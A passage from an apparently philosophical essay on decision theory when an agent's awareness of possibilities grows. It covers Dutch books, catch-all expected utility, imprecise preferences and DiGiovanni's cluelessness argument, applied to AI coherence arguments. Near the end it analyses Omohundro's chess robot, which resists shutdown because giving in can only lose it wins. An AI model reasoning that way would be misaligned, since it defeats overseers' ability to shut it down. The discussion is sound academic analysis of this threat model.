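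The agent in the election example can lose money by revising its credences when it thinks of a new possibility. Suppose it buys the Ash ticket for 60 cents, thinks of annulment, lowers its credence in Ash to 0.54 and sells the ticket back for 54 cents. It has lost 6 cents whatever happens in the election. But a bookmaker could rely on this only by knowing that the agent was about to think of annulment, and Gustafsson doesn't count losses to someone who knows more as a sign of irrationality. A different revision wouldn't remove the threat, because the agent must lower its credence in at least one candidate to give annulment any credence at all, and the bookmaker could have sold it that candidate's ticket instead.

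The best-response arguments, one of which Dmitri Gallow published in 2019, don't require a plan. When evidence rules out some states, the agent stops caring how its credences perform in those states. If it uses its old credences to evaluate new ones, the best are then those that conditionalization produces. Refinement rules out no states, so the same evaluation favours keeping the old credences. The friend who learns about ordoliberals must therefore keep a credence of 1/3 that Jan is a liberal, and may not give each of the four views 1/4. After an expansion, the old credences don't cover every state the agent recognizes, so it cannot use them to calculate which new credences would be best.

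Pettigrew thinks that even Conservatism applies only while an agent still accepts its old credences as a guide. Evidence seldom makes an agent abandon them, because the agent has usually considered beforehand that it might receive that evidence. A new possibility is a surprise, and the agent may realize that it would have started with different credences had it known of the possibility. Usually this disrupts only related beliefs. For example, realizing that Jan might be a leftist affects beliefs about Jan's politics but not about how many white rhinos are left.

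This view also allows an agent to change its mind without new evidence or awareness growth, which appears to be a drawback. Suppose its credence in rain moves from 0.4 to 0.6 for no reason. One standard measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. The two credences have a total inaccuracy of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 either way. A credence of 0.5 at both times would have totaled 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is lower whether or not it rains.

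Pettigrew replies that the agent can no longer choose what it believed earlier. It can only keep 0.4 or adopt 0.6, and neither is certain to be more accurate. This seems right, but one could excuse many losses from bets placed at different times in a similar way, since the agent cannot undo its earlier bets either. Anyone who accepts Pettigrew's reply therefore has less reason to think that sure-loss arguments apply to changes of belief at all.

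### When an agent expects its awareness to grow

For an agent that expects to think of something new, Steele and Stefánsson do propose a principle, which they call Awareness Reflection:

P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A)

On the left, P⁺ stands for the proposition that P⁺ will describe the agent's credences once it is more aware. If the agent supposes that its later credence in sunshine will be 0.4, its present credence on that supposition should also be 0.4. The agent should defer to its later self because that self will be just as rational and well informed and will have thought of more possibilities. The agent's current credence should therefore equal the average of the later credences it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

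A Dutch book supports the principle. Someone planning a trip to the beach suspects that they have overlooked some kind of weather, and expects to think of it soon. They believe there is a 50% chance that their credence in sunshine will then be 0.4. Supposing that it will be 0.4, however, their present credence in sunshine is 0.6, which violates Awareness Reflection. A bookmaker sells them three bets at prices they consider fair:

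- Bet 1 costs 30 cents and pays $1 if their credence becomes 0.4 and the day is sunny.
- Bet 2 costs 30 cents and pays 60 cents if their credence does not become 0.4.
- Bet 3 costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if their credence becomes 0.4.

If their credence does become 0.4, the bookmaker buys a fourth bet from them for 40 cents, which is now its fair price. They must pay the bookmaker $1 if the day is sunny. Their gains and losses, in cents, are:

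| | Credence does not become 0.4 | Credence becomes 0.4, sunny | Credence becomes 0.4, not sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −30 | +70 | −30 |
| Bet 2 | +30 | −30 | −30 |
| Bet 3 | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Bet 4 | not made | −60 | +40 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

They lose 10 cents whatever happens. The bookmaker doesn't need to know that the overlooked weather is mist, or whether thinking of it will change the person's credence to 0.4. The loss therefore shows that the person's own credences conflict, whereas the loss on the Ash ticket came from the bookmaker's extra knowledge.

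The argument requires the agent to expect its awareness to grow and to have credences about what it will believe afterwards. The agent must also be certain that nothing else will distort its beliefs in the meantime, such as a mind-altering drug or an experience that transforms its whole outlook. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person can predict how their credence in something familiar, such as sunshine, might change without knowing what will change it. This is their reply to the doubt that anyone can predict the effect of an idea they have not had. The principle still doesn't apply to the agent in the election example, because that agent never suspected that its list was incomplete.

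Even when these conditions hold, the agent need not keep its old ratios. Steele and Stefánsson describe a beachgoer with a credence of 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some other weather. The beachgoer expects to end up with either 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud or 0.2 in sun and 0.6 in cloud, and considers these equally likely. The expected future credence in each is still 0.4, so the beachgoer satisfies Awareness Reflection. Yet the beachgoer is certain that the ratio of sun to cloud will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3.

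Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for preferences. Suppose the beachgoer prefers the beach but predicts that they will prefer to stay at home once they think of the weather they have overlooked. They would then pay something now to remove the option of staying at home, which would stop them from choosing it when they are more aware. This looks irrational, though paying to restrict one's later choices isn't always a mistake. Parents who still remember the sleepless nights might reasonably take steps to prevent themselves from having another child when the memory has faded.

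### Two coherent AIs with different beliefs

Suppose two AI systems each manage a data centre whose power use has suddenly risen. Both have a credence of 0.55 that the cooling is faulty and 0.45 that the computers are doing more work for legitimate users. Both then think of a third explanation, that an intruder is running hidden programs, and give it a credence of 0.2. One system treats the intruder like the second tenant and keeps the ratio between its two original credences. The other treats the intruder like Stonehenge, as a case of a possibility it had already considered, that the computers are doing extra work.

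| | Both AIs before | First AI after | Second AI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cooling | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Legitimate extra work | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Intruder | not considered | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| What it checks first | Cooling | Running programs | Cooling |

If both checks take the same effort and finding the cause is equally valuable either way, each AI maximizes expected utility by first checking wherever the cause is more likely to be. The first AI now has a credence of 0.56 that the computers are doing extra work of some kind, so it checks the programs. The second still checks the cooling. Both AIs' credences are coherent before and after the change, which neither foresaw, so Awareness Reflection doesn't apply. One may have better judgement about intruders, but we can't tell which from coherence alone.

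An overseer who had watched both AIs until then would have seen no difference between them. Even if step 3 of the coherence argument is right and advanced AI will be an expected utility maximizer, we can predict less about its behaviour from this than it seems, because it describes how the AI's choices fit together at any one time but not how they will change when the AI thinks of something new. If Pettigrew is right that most disruptions are local, the overseer can still rely on predictions about matters the new possibility doesn't affect. A designer could also make the AI easier to predict by building in a fixed rule for assigning credences to a longer list of possibilities, but those predictions would depend on knowing the AI's design.

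The freedom to revise matters more for an AI that commits itself in advance. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its prior and follows it whatever it later observes. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises the possibility that early AIs with general abilities will compete with one another and rush into such commitments before they have thought of everything relevant. It proposes that an agent revise its prior when its awareness grows, then reconsider the commitment using the revised prior. Since coherence does not determine the revised prior, two such agents could make the same commitment for the same reasons, think of the same new possibility, and disagree about whether to keep the commitment.

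## Expected utility with a placeholder for the unknown

The agents that thought of an annulled election or an intruder had not expected any new possibility. An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can add a catch-all, a placeholder for possibilities it cannot describe. If it gives the catch-all a probability and a utility, it can calculate expected utilities as before. This is the best defence of expected utility in large worlds. If it works, premise 1 of the coherence argument could apply even to agents that know they have missed something.

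### A column for the unknown

Steele and Stefánsson use solar radiation management as their main example. One version would put reflective particles into the stratosphere, where they would send a little sunlight back into space, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to counteract climate change. Steele and Stefánsson represent what a policy-maker may have overlooked by adding a column headed "??" to the decision table. They don't put numbers in it, but suppose the policy-maker has these probabilities and utilities:

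| | Would cool the planet without smog | Would cool the planet but cause severe smog | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Deploy | 14 | 2 | −100 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two known cases have a combined probability of 0.9, and deploying is worth 10 on average in them. The expected utility of deploying is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. Not deploying is worth 0, so the policy-maker refuses to deploy, even though deploying is better in both of the cases they can describe. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the catch-all makes this refusal consistent with maximizing expected utility, although it may look like caution overriding expected utility.

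The choice depends heavily on numbers that are hard to estimate. If the catch-all were worth −90, the two options would tie, and at −80 the policy-maker would deploy. At −100, reducing its probability from 0.1 to 0.09 would also favor deploying, because 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 100 = 0.1. The choice also depends on the zero in the bottom right corner, since climate change may bring surprises of its own. If those are worth −20, not deploying has an expected utility of −2, and deploying is better.

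Steele and Stefánsson call their catch-all "subjective" because it covers only what the agent suspects it has missed. The agent that bought both election tickets suspected nothing, so it had no catch-all column to help it. A policy-maker may also suspect gaps within a known case. For example, severe smog might come with no other change to natural systems, or with some other change that nobody can yet describe. The policy-maker can then add a smaller catch-all inside the smog column.

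We can also infer probabilities and utilities from choices. If the policy-maker would deploy in every known case but refuses overall, the catch-all must be bad enough to outweigh the known benefits. But a single refusal isn't enough to determine both the catch-all's probability and its utility. The policy-maker would refuse if the catch-all had a utility of −100 and a probability of 0.1, but also if it had a utility of −1,000 and a probability of 0.01.

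### Measuring attitudes to the unknown

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014, a draft of an article published in 2017) shows how to separate the two numbers. In its example, a traveller can sail from Spain to India by a familiar route around Africa or an untried route to the west. The traveller has thought of two results, arriving safely and sinking, and adds a third, "none of the above". A state specifies the result of each route, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. Four are fully described, and the other five contain "none of the above" at least once.

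We can find the probability of a surprise by offering the traveller a choice between a bet that pays a prize if one of those five states occurs and a lottery for the same prize. If the traveller is indifferent when the lottery has a 30% chance of winning, the probability is 0.3. We can find the utility of a surprise by offering a bet whose prize in those five states is whatever new result the traveller discovers. If the traveller finds this prize as good as a 40% chance of arriving safely and a 60% chance of sinking, and arriving has a utility of 1 and sinking 0, the unknown result has a utility of 0.4.

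These bets must be possible to settle, so the unknown can be a prize only in the five states that contain it. If both routes turn out as expected, there is no undiscovered result to hand over. This restriction leaves a gap in the usual proof. Independence normally ensures that an agent's ranking of two prizes in some states does not depend on what it would get in the others, but not when one of the prizes is undefined in those other states.

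Karni and Vierø fill the gap with an axiom called separability. If the traveller prefers the unknown to some known prize in the five partly described states, this preference must not depend on what the traveller would get in the other four. They prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy separability and versions of the usual axioms, the agent acts as if it had a probability for each of the nine states and a utility for the unknown.

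Suppose the traveller is sure the familiar route will bring no surprises and gives it an 80% chance of success. The western route has a 50% chance of success, a 20% chance of sinking and a 30% chance of something unknown. If the unknown has a utility of 0.4, the western route's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62, compared with 0.8 for the familiar route. The traveller would go west only if the unknown had a utility above 1, which would make it better than reaching India.

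However, the theorem gives the unknown only one utility, whichever action produces it. The policy-maker's table had −100 for surprises from deploying and 0 or −20 for surprises from not deploying. Karni and Vierø's agent could express such a worry only by judging surprises from deploying to be more likely, not worse. Vierø later considered a setting in which unknowns may differ.

Suppose the traveller sails west and discovers a continent. "None of the above" now excludes three results, and there are 4 × 4 = 16 states, of which seven are partly described. Karni and Vierø add axioms that link the traveller's preferences before and after the discovery. Two of these axioms preserve probability ratios, one among the states that were already fully described and the other among those that were not. Both are therefore open to the same kind of counterexample as reverse Bayesianism.

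The main axioms allow the traveller to raise or lower the catch-all's probability after a discovery, and so to expect more surprises or fewer. Karni and Vierø note that explorers who found new parts of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions. They offer an optional axiom for each response.

### Plans over time

An agent that expects many discoveries faces a more complicated future. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) gives an example with two possible actions and only one known consequence. There are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. Without discoveries, a tree that began with 4 branches would have 16 after two periods and 64 after three. The number of histories grows faster with discoveries because each one adds a consequence that later actions might have.

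Vierø keeps the problem manageable with an axiom that requires the agent to treat all undiscovered consequences alike, whenever and however it might discover them. Together with eight other axioms, this implies that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of expected utilities, in which every unknown consequence has the same utility.

The agent's plans are consistent looking forward, but not always looking back. Vierø imagines an investor whose business makes plastic for water bottles. The investor can plan how much to spend and save in each future they can describe. If someone discovers that the plastic is toxic, the investor may want a different plan, but will still think the old one was right given what they were aware of at the time.

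Another axiom requires the agent's attitude to the unknown to stay the same after each discovery. Even if three discoveries in a row are disasters, the investor must expect the next unknown consequence to be as good as they would have expected before those discoveries. Vierø calls this axiom "perhaps, the most controversial", but argues that someone who knows nothing about undiscovered consequences can reasonably keep the same attitude to them. The axiom is hard to reconcile with Steele and Stefánsson's suggestion that a policy-maker can judge the unknown effects of geoengineering by how past technologies turned out. If past surprises can help set the utility of the unknown, later surprises should be able to change it.

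### Savage's theorem with a changing list

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) uses no placeholder. At any given time, the agent has a list of states and a list of outcomes, and either list may be incomplete or too coarse. For example, a planner choosing where to build a nuclear power plant on an island may not have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without distinguishing the directions it could come from.

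Dietrich proves that if preferences satisfy six axioms, the agent maximizes expected utility with whatever lists of outcomes and states it has. When the lists change, the utilities of remaining outcomes can change only in scale, the probabilities of remaining events keep their ratios, and enough probabilities stay fixed to provide a constant measure of risk. Savage's theorem is the special case in which the lists never change, though Dietrich's version also allows finite lists of states, which Savage's does not.

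These rules still allow some strange changes of mind. Suppose an agent treats war between two countries as a single possibility and gives it a probability of 0.3. It then distinguishes an attack by the first country from an attack by the second and gives each a probability of 0.05, so war now has a probability of 0.1. The ratio rule does not forbid this, because "war" as an undivided possibility is no longer on the list. If the agent had paid 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in the event of war, it would now sell the ticket for 10 cents, losing 20 cents whether or not war broke out.

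Dietrich describes a stricter rule that would prevent such changes, but doubts that it is realistic, since the agent would have to evaluate coarse possibilities as if it already had their details in mind. The theorem also takes the agent's lists as given. If the planner has not distinguished between tsunamis from the east and tsunamis from the west, the theory makes no prediction about whether they would build a sea wall on the east coast, because the wall's value depends on that distinction.

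### Where the catch-all's numbers come from

Steele and Stefánsson think that reasoning with a catch-all is less unusual than it looks. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and attacks by magpies. They can still estimate how likely such an incident is and whether it would affect cycling or driving more. Unlike the commuter, who leaves out details that seem irrelevant, a policy-maker may leave out crucial details because they can't think of them. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge this difference but doubt that it matters much. It does affect how much evidence each has, though, since a commuter may have made the same journey hundreds of times and nobody has ever deployed geoengineering on a global scale.

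Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, offers a more precise way to set the catch-all's probability. Suppose an agency funds one research project a year. It cannot name discoveries that nobody has made, but it can ask whether next year's result will be of a new kind. Assume it funds projects in a similar way each year, so that the order of new and familiar results does not matter. Assume also that its credence in a new kind depends only on how many results and how many kinds it has seen, and its credence in a familiar kind only on how often that kind has appeared and how many results there have been. After T results of k different kinds, its credence that the next will be new is then

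P(new) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly the agency expected novelty at the start, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) reflects how much past novelty makes it expect more. If the agency has already seen a particular kind of result n times, its credence that the next result will be of that kind is (n − α) / (T + θ).

Suppose two agencies have both seen ten results of four kinds, and both have θ = 1. If the first has α = 0, its credence in a new kind is 1/11, or about 9%, which follows a rule that Schipper traces to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1838. If the second has α = 0.5, its credence is 3/11, or about 27%. Schipper shows how to infer α and θ from an agent's choices, so the formula describes the agent's beliefs but doesn't determine which α and θ it should adopt. If the agencies used these credences for the catch-all in the geoengineering table, the first would be indifferent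 about deploying, and the second would give deployment an expected utility of −20.

The formula also requires the agent to treat each occasion as similar to the others, which is questionable for geoengineering. An agent could look at the record of past technologies, but it would have to decide which ones were similar enough to count. Even then, the formula would give only the probability of something new, not its utility.

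*Unintended Consequences* shows why experience might not correct a bad estimate. It models an agent that is unsure what causes what, acts on its beliefs and revises them based on the results. If the agent sees something that none of its causal models can explain, Bayes' rule gives no answer, so the agent switches to another set of beliefs. In one example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it. Many of the cobras escape and the wild population grows, so the governor learns that the policy was a mistake.

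The paper contrasts the governor with an imaginary tribe who perform a ritual every morning because they believe the sun will not rise without it. They never skip a day, so they never see evidence against their belief. In general, an agent in the model may never reach correct beliefs or settle into stable behaviour, even after infinitely many rounds. A policy-maker who refuses to deploy geoengineering because of an overly pessimistic catch-all may be in the tribe's position, avoiding the experiment that could have shown their estimate was wrong.

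### A forecast or a taste for surprise

The utility of the catch-all could represent a forecast of how good or bad the unknown will be, or only how much the agent likes surprises. Karni and Vierø interpret it as fear or excitement about the unknown. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can evaluate experiences unlike any they have had, except by how much they value discovery itself.

Steele and Stefánsson reply that people can often say more than this. They agree that a taste for surprise matters when someone goes to a film festival hoping to discover a new genre. But a policy-maker deciding on geoengineering can also consider that the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems. For this reason, even someone who loved surprises could give the catch-all a very low utility.

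This reply seems right, but the theorems don't identify which kind of attitude an agent has. A policy-maker who expects a disaster and one who just dislikes the unknown could both assign −100 to the unknown and make the same choices. Evidence about past technologies could show that the first policy-maker was mistaken, but it would give the second no reason to change. Vierø describes the number both as what the agent expects of undiscovered consequences and as how it feels about discovering them.

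### Rules of thumb

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that if an agent has often discovered new possibilities, it should infer that it is probably still missing some. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Grant and Quiggin also argued that such an agent must estimate probabilities by induction and evaluate its options by heuristics. Standard theory assumes that the agent uses calculations instead.

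Relying on induction need not conflict with expected utility, since Schipper's formula is itself a way of predicting novelty from past experience. Heuristics are harder to reconcile with expected utility. Suppose a policy-maker refuses to deploy because of the rule "Never do to the whole planet what nobody has tried on a smaller scale". If the catch-all has a probability of 0.1, giving it any utility below −90 explains the refusal. If its probability were 0.001, its utility would have to be below −9,990. If the policy-maker would refuse at any probability above zero, no finite utility is low enough to explain the refusal in every case.

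Such a policy-maker violates continuity, but that need not lead to a sure loss, as Bales's example of paying a penny to reduce a risk showed. A rule of thumb that gives more weight to likelier surprises might fit expected utility better, but then the expected utility calculation would only describe choices the agent made by that rule.

### Refusing every plan

Even an agent that calculates expected utilities may not be able to plan ahead in the way Savage's theory requires. Piermont's *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (2017) gives the example of Hal, who wants a new phone in six months. His mother will buy it, so he must leave her instructions today. If he is unsure only about prices, he can say which phone to buy at each combination of prices. But if he suspects that he will hear about a phone he has never considered, he cannot write instructions that cover it.

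Piermont proves that an agent aware of every option is always willing to commit to some contingent plan, which specifies what to choose in each situation. An agent that suspects it has missed some options may reject every such plan and pay to postpone its choice. Only an agent with this suspicion rejects every plan.

A catch-all can explain Hal's choice. Suppose the phone he would get under the best plan is worth 10, waiting costs 1, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that he will hear about a phone worth 20. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 11, so he should wait. But to an observer who considers only the phones Hal knows about, paying to wait is a dominated strategy, because free instructions would have got him an equally good phone in every situation. Hal maximizes expected utility, but he does so by postponing part of his decision rather than settling on a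 complete plan in advance.

Another of Piermont's examples shows that hearing about one new option can change the catch-all itself. Hal's mother offers him a job writing a program, and he knows two suitable languages. She knows of a third, Haskell, that would sometimes be better for both. But if she mentions it, he may realize how little he knows about programming, decide that he could do better on his own than he had thought, and turn the job down. So she says nothing, and they agree on a contract that is worse for both than one that allowed Haskell.

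### Whether an agent must reason this way

Premise 1 requires that an agent be open to a dominated strategy if it doesn't maximize expected utility with a catch-all. Showing that an agent can maximize expected utility this way is not enough. Karni and Vierø defend their additional axioms by arguing that they are intuitively plausible, not by showing that violating them leads to a sure loss.

Separability is the most promising candidate for a money-pump argument, because it resembles independence. Suppose the traveller pays a trader to exchange a known prize for whatever they discover, then pays again to reverse the exchange after the discovery. The trader profits both times. But by the second exchange the traveller knows what the surprise is and may be disappointed with it. If so, the loss would result from what the traveller learned and would not show that their original preferences were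 inconsistent.

It is even harder to see how a money pump could support a fixed attitude to the unknown, since an agent that becomes warier after several bad surprises may only be learning from them. Steele and Stefánsson's Dutch book for Awareness Reflection doesn't settle the catch-all's probability, because the principle only ties it to the credences the agent expects to have later. Two policy-makers who give the catch-all probabilities of 0.09 and 0.1 can both satisfy the principle, but if both give it a utility of −100, they will make opposite choices about deploying.

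This freedom makes it harder to predict what a coherent AI will do. Two AIs could agree about every known outcome, yet one could avoid untried actions because its catch-all is pessimistic while the other seeks them out because its catch-all is optimistic. Pessimism would not stop Omohundro's chess robot from trying unfamiliar ways to avoid shutdown, because the robot expects to win no further games if it gives in, and no surprise can leave it with fewer than none. Unless it suspects that giving in might somehow lead to more wins, it has nothing to lose by resisting. Pessimism about the unknown can restrain an AI only if a surprise could turn out worse, by the AI's own values, than being shut down.

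The theorems also assume completeness, so Karni and Vierø's traveller must be able to compare an undiscovered result with any gamble between arriving safely and sinking. Steele and Stefánsson require less, allowing expected utilities to be rough or imprecise. If the policy-maker can say only that the catch-all is worth between −50 and −150, the expected utility of deploying is between 4 and −6, and the calculation doesn't settle whether to deploy.

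## How unawareness can leave preferences incomplete

The policy-maker who could value the catch-all only roughly has a preferential gap between deploying geoengineering and not deploying it. If deploying became slightly cheaper, its expected utility, which was between −6 and 4, might rise to between −5.9 and 4.1, and the policy-maker would still prefer neither option. Someone who had been indifferent would now prefer deploying. This policy-maker violates completeness because of what they don't know about deploying, even if their values are definite.

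### One description, several values

An agent can have the same problem with possibilities it has thought of, if it knows them only in outline. The conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear can release a moth or uproot the cactus by hand. Either way, success means land clear of cactus, but this description leaves out what happens to the land next. Other weeds might take over, and the moths might turn to native plants once they run out of cactus. Or the native plants and the farms might come back. A conservationist who has not worked through such details may still sense that clearing the land could turn out much better or worse than it sounds.

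Several valuations then fit what the conservationist knows. A valuation fills in the missing details and gives each option an expected value. Suppose the moths have a 50% chance of clearing the land and do nothing if they fail. On a pessimistic valuation, land cleared by moths is worth −4, so releasing them has an expected value of 0.5 × (−4) = −2. On an optimistic valuation, the cleared land is worth 10, so the expected value is 5. Uprooting, which is certain to work but covers less land, is worth 0 on the pessimistic valuation and 3 on the optimistic one. If valuations in between fit too, releasing the moths has an imprecise expected value of [−2, 5] and uprooting has one of [0, 3].

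The moth is better on the optimistic valuation and worse on the pessimistic one, so the conservationist has a preferential gap. Here the intervals alone are enough to show it. Wherever the moth is worth 5, uprooting is worth at most 3, and wherever the moth is worth −2, uprooting is worth at least 0. Intervals that overlap without one lying inside the other don't settle the matter. Suppose a donor offers the moths for free, which adds 1 to their value whatever happens. The conservationist could also release a beetle that eats weeds as well as cactus, but would damage any farms that came back:

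| | Pessimistic valuation | Optimistic valuation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and release moths | −2 | 5 | [−2, 5] |
| Uproot by hand | 0 | 3 | [0, 3] |
| Release free moths | −1 | 6 | [−1, 6] |
| Release beetles | 6 | −1 | [−1, 6] |

The free moths and the beetles have the same interval, which overlaps most of the interval for the bought moths. But the free moths are better than the bought moths by 1 on every valuation, while the beetles are better on one valuation and worse on the other. The agent therefore has to compare two options on each valuation to find out whether they are comparable.

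Under the maximality rule, an agent may choose any option unless an available alternative has a higher expected value on every valuation. The rule rules out buying the moths, because getting moths for free is better, but the conservationist may choose any of the other three options.

The standard theory assumes that an agent is fully aware of all relevant prospects and has a definite belief, desire and preference about each. The philosopher Richard Bradley relaxes both assumptions in *Imprecise Bayesianism* (2017). He represents the agent with a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function, instead of a single pair. The agent prefers one option to another only if every pair ranks it higher.

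Bradley aims to say what full rationality requires of an agent with limits, rather than to describe human mistakes. On this view, an agent can have preferential gaps without being irrational, which would undermine premise 1 of the coherence argument. But the representation doesn't show that such an agent can avoid dominated strategies, or explain how the agent came to have several pairs instead of one.

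### From full awareness to a range of probabilities

Unawareness alone can produce the set of probabilities. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Ambiguity and awareness*, start with an agent that is aware of everything relevant and maximizes expected utility. They then work out what preferences it would have if it were unaware of some propositions.

In their example, a policy-maker can respond to an epidemic with a quarantine or a cheap hygiene campaign. The quarantine has a 4/5 chance of working, but its high cost reduces the value of success to 1/2, so its expected utility is 0.4. The campaign is worth 1 if it contains the disease and 0 if it doesn't. The policy-maker knows that the campaign's success depends on how many people comply, but hasn't thought of household size. In fact, the campaign has a 7/11 chance of success (64%) if households are small and a 9/26 chance (35%) if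 they are large.

The policy-maker has seen trials from other countries whose results differ too much to be due to chance, but doesn't know why. They could average the results, or guess how closely their country resembles each of the others. Grant and colleagues object that the average ignores whatever makes the country different, and that nobody could justify the guesses to the public. They propose accepting instead that the campaign's chance of success could be anything from 35% to 64%. The quarantine's 0.4 lies inside this range, so neither response is better at every probability in the range.

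They generalize this with an axiom called unanimity, under which a partly aware agent clearly prefers one act to another if and only if the fully aware agent would prefer it whatever the truth about the missing propositions. The partly aware agent's set of probabilities then consists of those the fully aware agent could have after learning that truth, and all mixtures of them.

If the policy-maker thinks of household size and gives small households their correct probability of 11/24, the range for the campaign's chance of success shrinks to a single number, 11/24 × 7/11 + 13/24 × 9/26 = 23/48, or about 0.48. This is higher than 0.4, so the policy-maker now prefers the campaign.

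The model covers only possibilities that are too coarse, so it does not apply to a walker whose list leaves out hail. It also assumes that the policy-maker has the right range without knowing what causes it. This is plausible here because the trials conflict, but someone who had seen only one trial might have a precise probability and see no reason to doubt it.

In the model, the policy-maker's clear preferences are incomplete, but the preferences they act on need not be. They can still rank every option, for example by its worst case. The campaign's worst case is 0.35, so they would choose the quarantine. But ranking options this way violates independence, which Grant and colleagues require in full only of a fully aware agent. The policy-maker could satisfy both completeness and independence by guessing how much weight to give each country's trial. They would then be an expected utility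 maximizer, but would have no good reason to choose those weights over others. So unawareness doesn't rule out complete preferences that satisfy independence, but it makes them harder to justify.

### The argument that severe unawareness leaves most options incomparable

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that some agents have such gaps nearly everywhere. Impartial altruists want the best total consequences for everyone, however far away in space or time. DiGiovanni represents what such a person is aware of with a set of coarse possibilities plus a catch-all. Each coarse possibility covers many finer ones, which the altruist can describe roughly but cannot weigh against one another with any precision. An action therefore has a set of expected values, one for each acceptable way of weighing these possibilities, and it is better than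 another action only if its expected value is higher under every acceptable weighting.

DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they want to. One calculation supposes that the research changes the probabilities of four kinds of long-term future, and varies only the value of a future run by benevolent humans:

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value in first case | Value in second case |
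|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research makes rogue AI less likely in both cases, but its overall effect is good in one and bad in the other. DiGiovanni doubts that we can rule out either value, since we don't know how wisely people would reflect before making their values permanent. We might also be wrong about what the research does. For example, it could speed up AI development or make companies complacent.

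It is hard to narrow the range by dividing the future into finer categories, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features that distinguish them, and each category needs its own catch-all. The possibilities we have already thought of may also be a biased sample, because people tend to notice ideas that interest them. So if we discovered one more danger of AI control research, we still would not know whether the undiscovered effects are mostly bad.

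*Cluelessness*, a summary that DiGiovanni (2026) wrote to invite criticism, divides the argument into three premises. The first is that to prefer one action to another for its total consequences, we need grounds to think that an idealized version of ourselves would give it a higher expected value. The second is that we have no such grounds if our understanding is coarse enough, and the third is that our understanding of total consequences is that coarse. DiGiovanni exempts everyday decisions, where we understand what makes things happen and have a long record of success.

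Although the argument is about altruists, DiGiovanni says it also applies to any very far-reaching value system. An AI that cared about many details of the distant future would face a similar difficulty. An AI that wanted as many chess games won as possible, anywhere and at any time, might be equally unsure of its actions' effects, but it could easily value an outcome once it knew the number of wins. Omohundro's robot has an even easier decision, because it knows it will win no more games if its owner unplugs it.

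The argument also concerns which preferences are justified, so it does not predict which preferences an AI will have. Training could give an AI a complete ranking of its options even if its evidence supported many other rankings equally well.

### Going with a best guess

In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 entries. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the entries did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, including DiGiovanni.

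Some critics reply that we can always act on a best guess, because we have to do something. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to pick an option is not a reason to think it better. Others say our hunches are probably at least slightly more reliable than chance, and that this is enough. DiGiovanni objects that hunches about total consequences may also reflect biases in which ideas have occurred to us, and that we can't tell how these biases balance against whatever makes the hunches reliable.

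In more familiar cases a rough guess can be good enough. The campaign against the epidemic beats the quarantine if the policy-maker gives small households a weight of more than about 19%, and they can be confident that the right weight is above that threshold without knowing it exactly. This fits DiGiovanni's own test, under which options are incomparable only if the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about missing details. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) finds it unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. Buhler adds that even an impartial altruist could justify a preference in at least some contrived cases, such as a button guaranteed to cause catastrophe overall.

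A related reply is that the effects we haven't thought of cancel out, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. But not knowing whether an effect is good or bad doesn't mean we have equal reason to expect either. DiGiovanni adds that discovering one new effect should change our view of the others, so they would no longer cancel out. Ben West proposes treating unawareness as a limit on computation, which offers another way to keep a best guess if the agent can estimate how much further thought would change it.

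### Whether maximality permits too much

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026), the competition's winning entry, argues against the maximality rule. Thornley imagines someone who knows so little about a claim that any probability from below 1% to above 99% is acceptable. This person must choose between an action that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, one that saves 100 lives if it is false, and one that saves one life for certain. Maximality permits saving the one life, because each of the other actions is worse on some acceptable probability. But on every acceptable probability, at least one of the other actions is better than saving one life.

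The person could also toss a coin to decide which of the two risky options to take. This saves 50 lives on average whatever the probability of the claim, so on every valuation it is better than saving one life. Thornley points out that, more generally and under some technical conditions, any option that is best on none of the acceptable probability functions is worse on all of them than some lottery over the other options.

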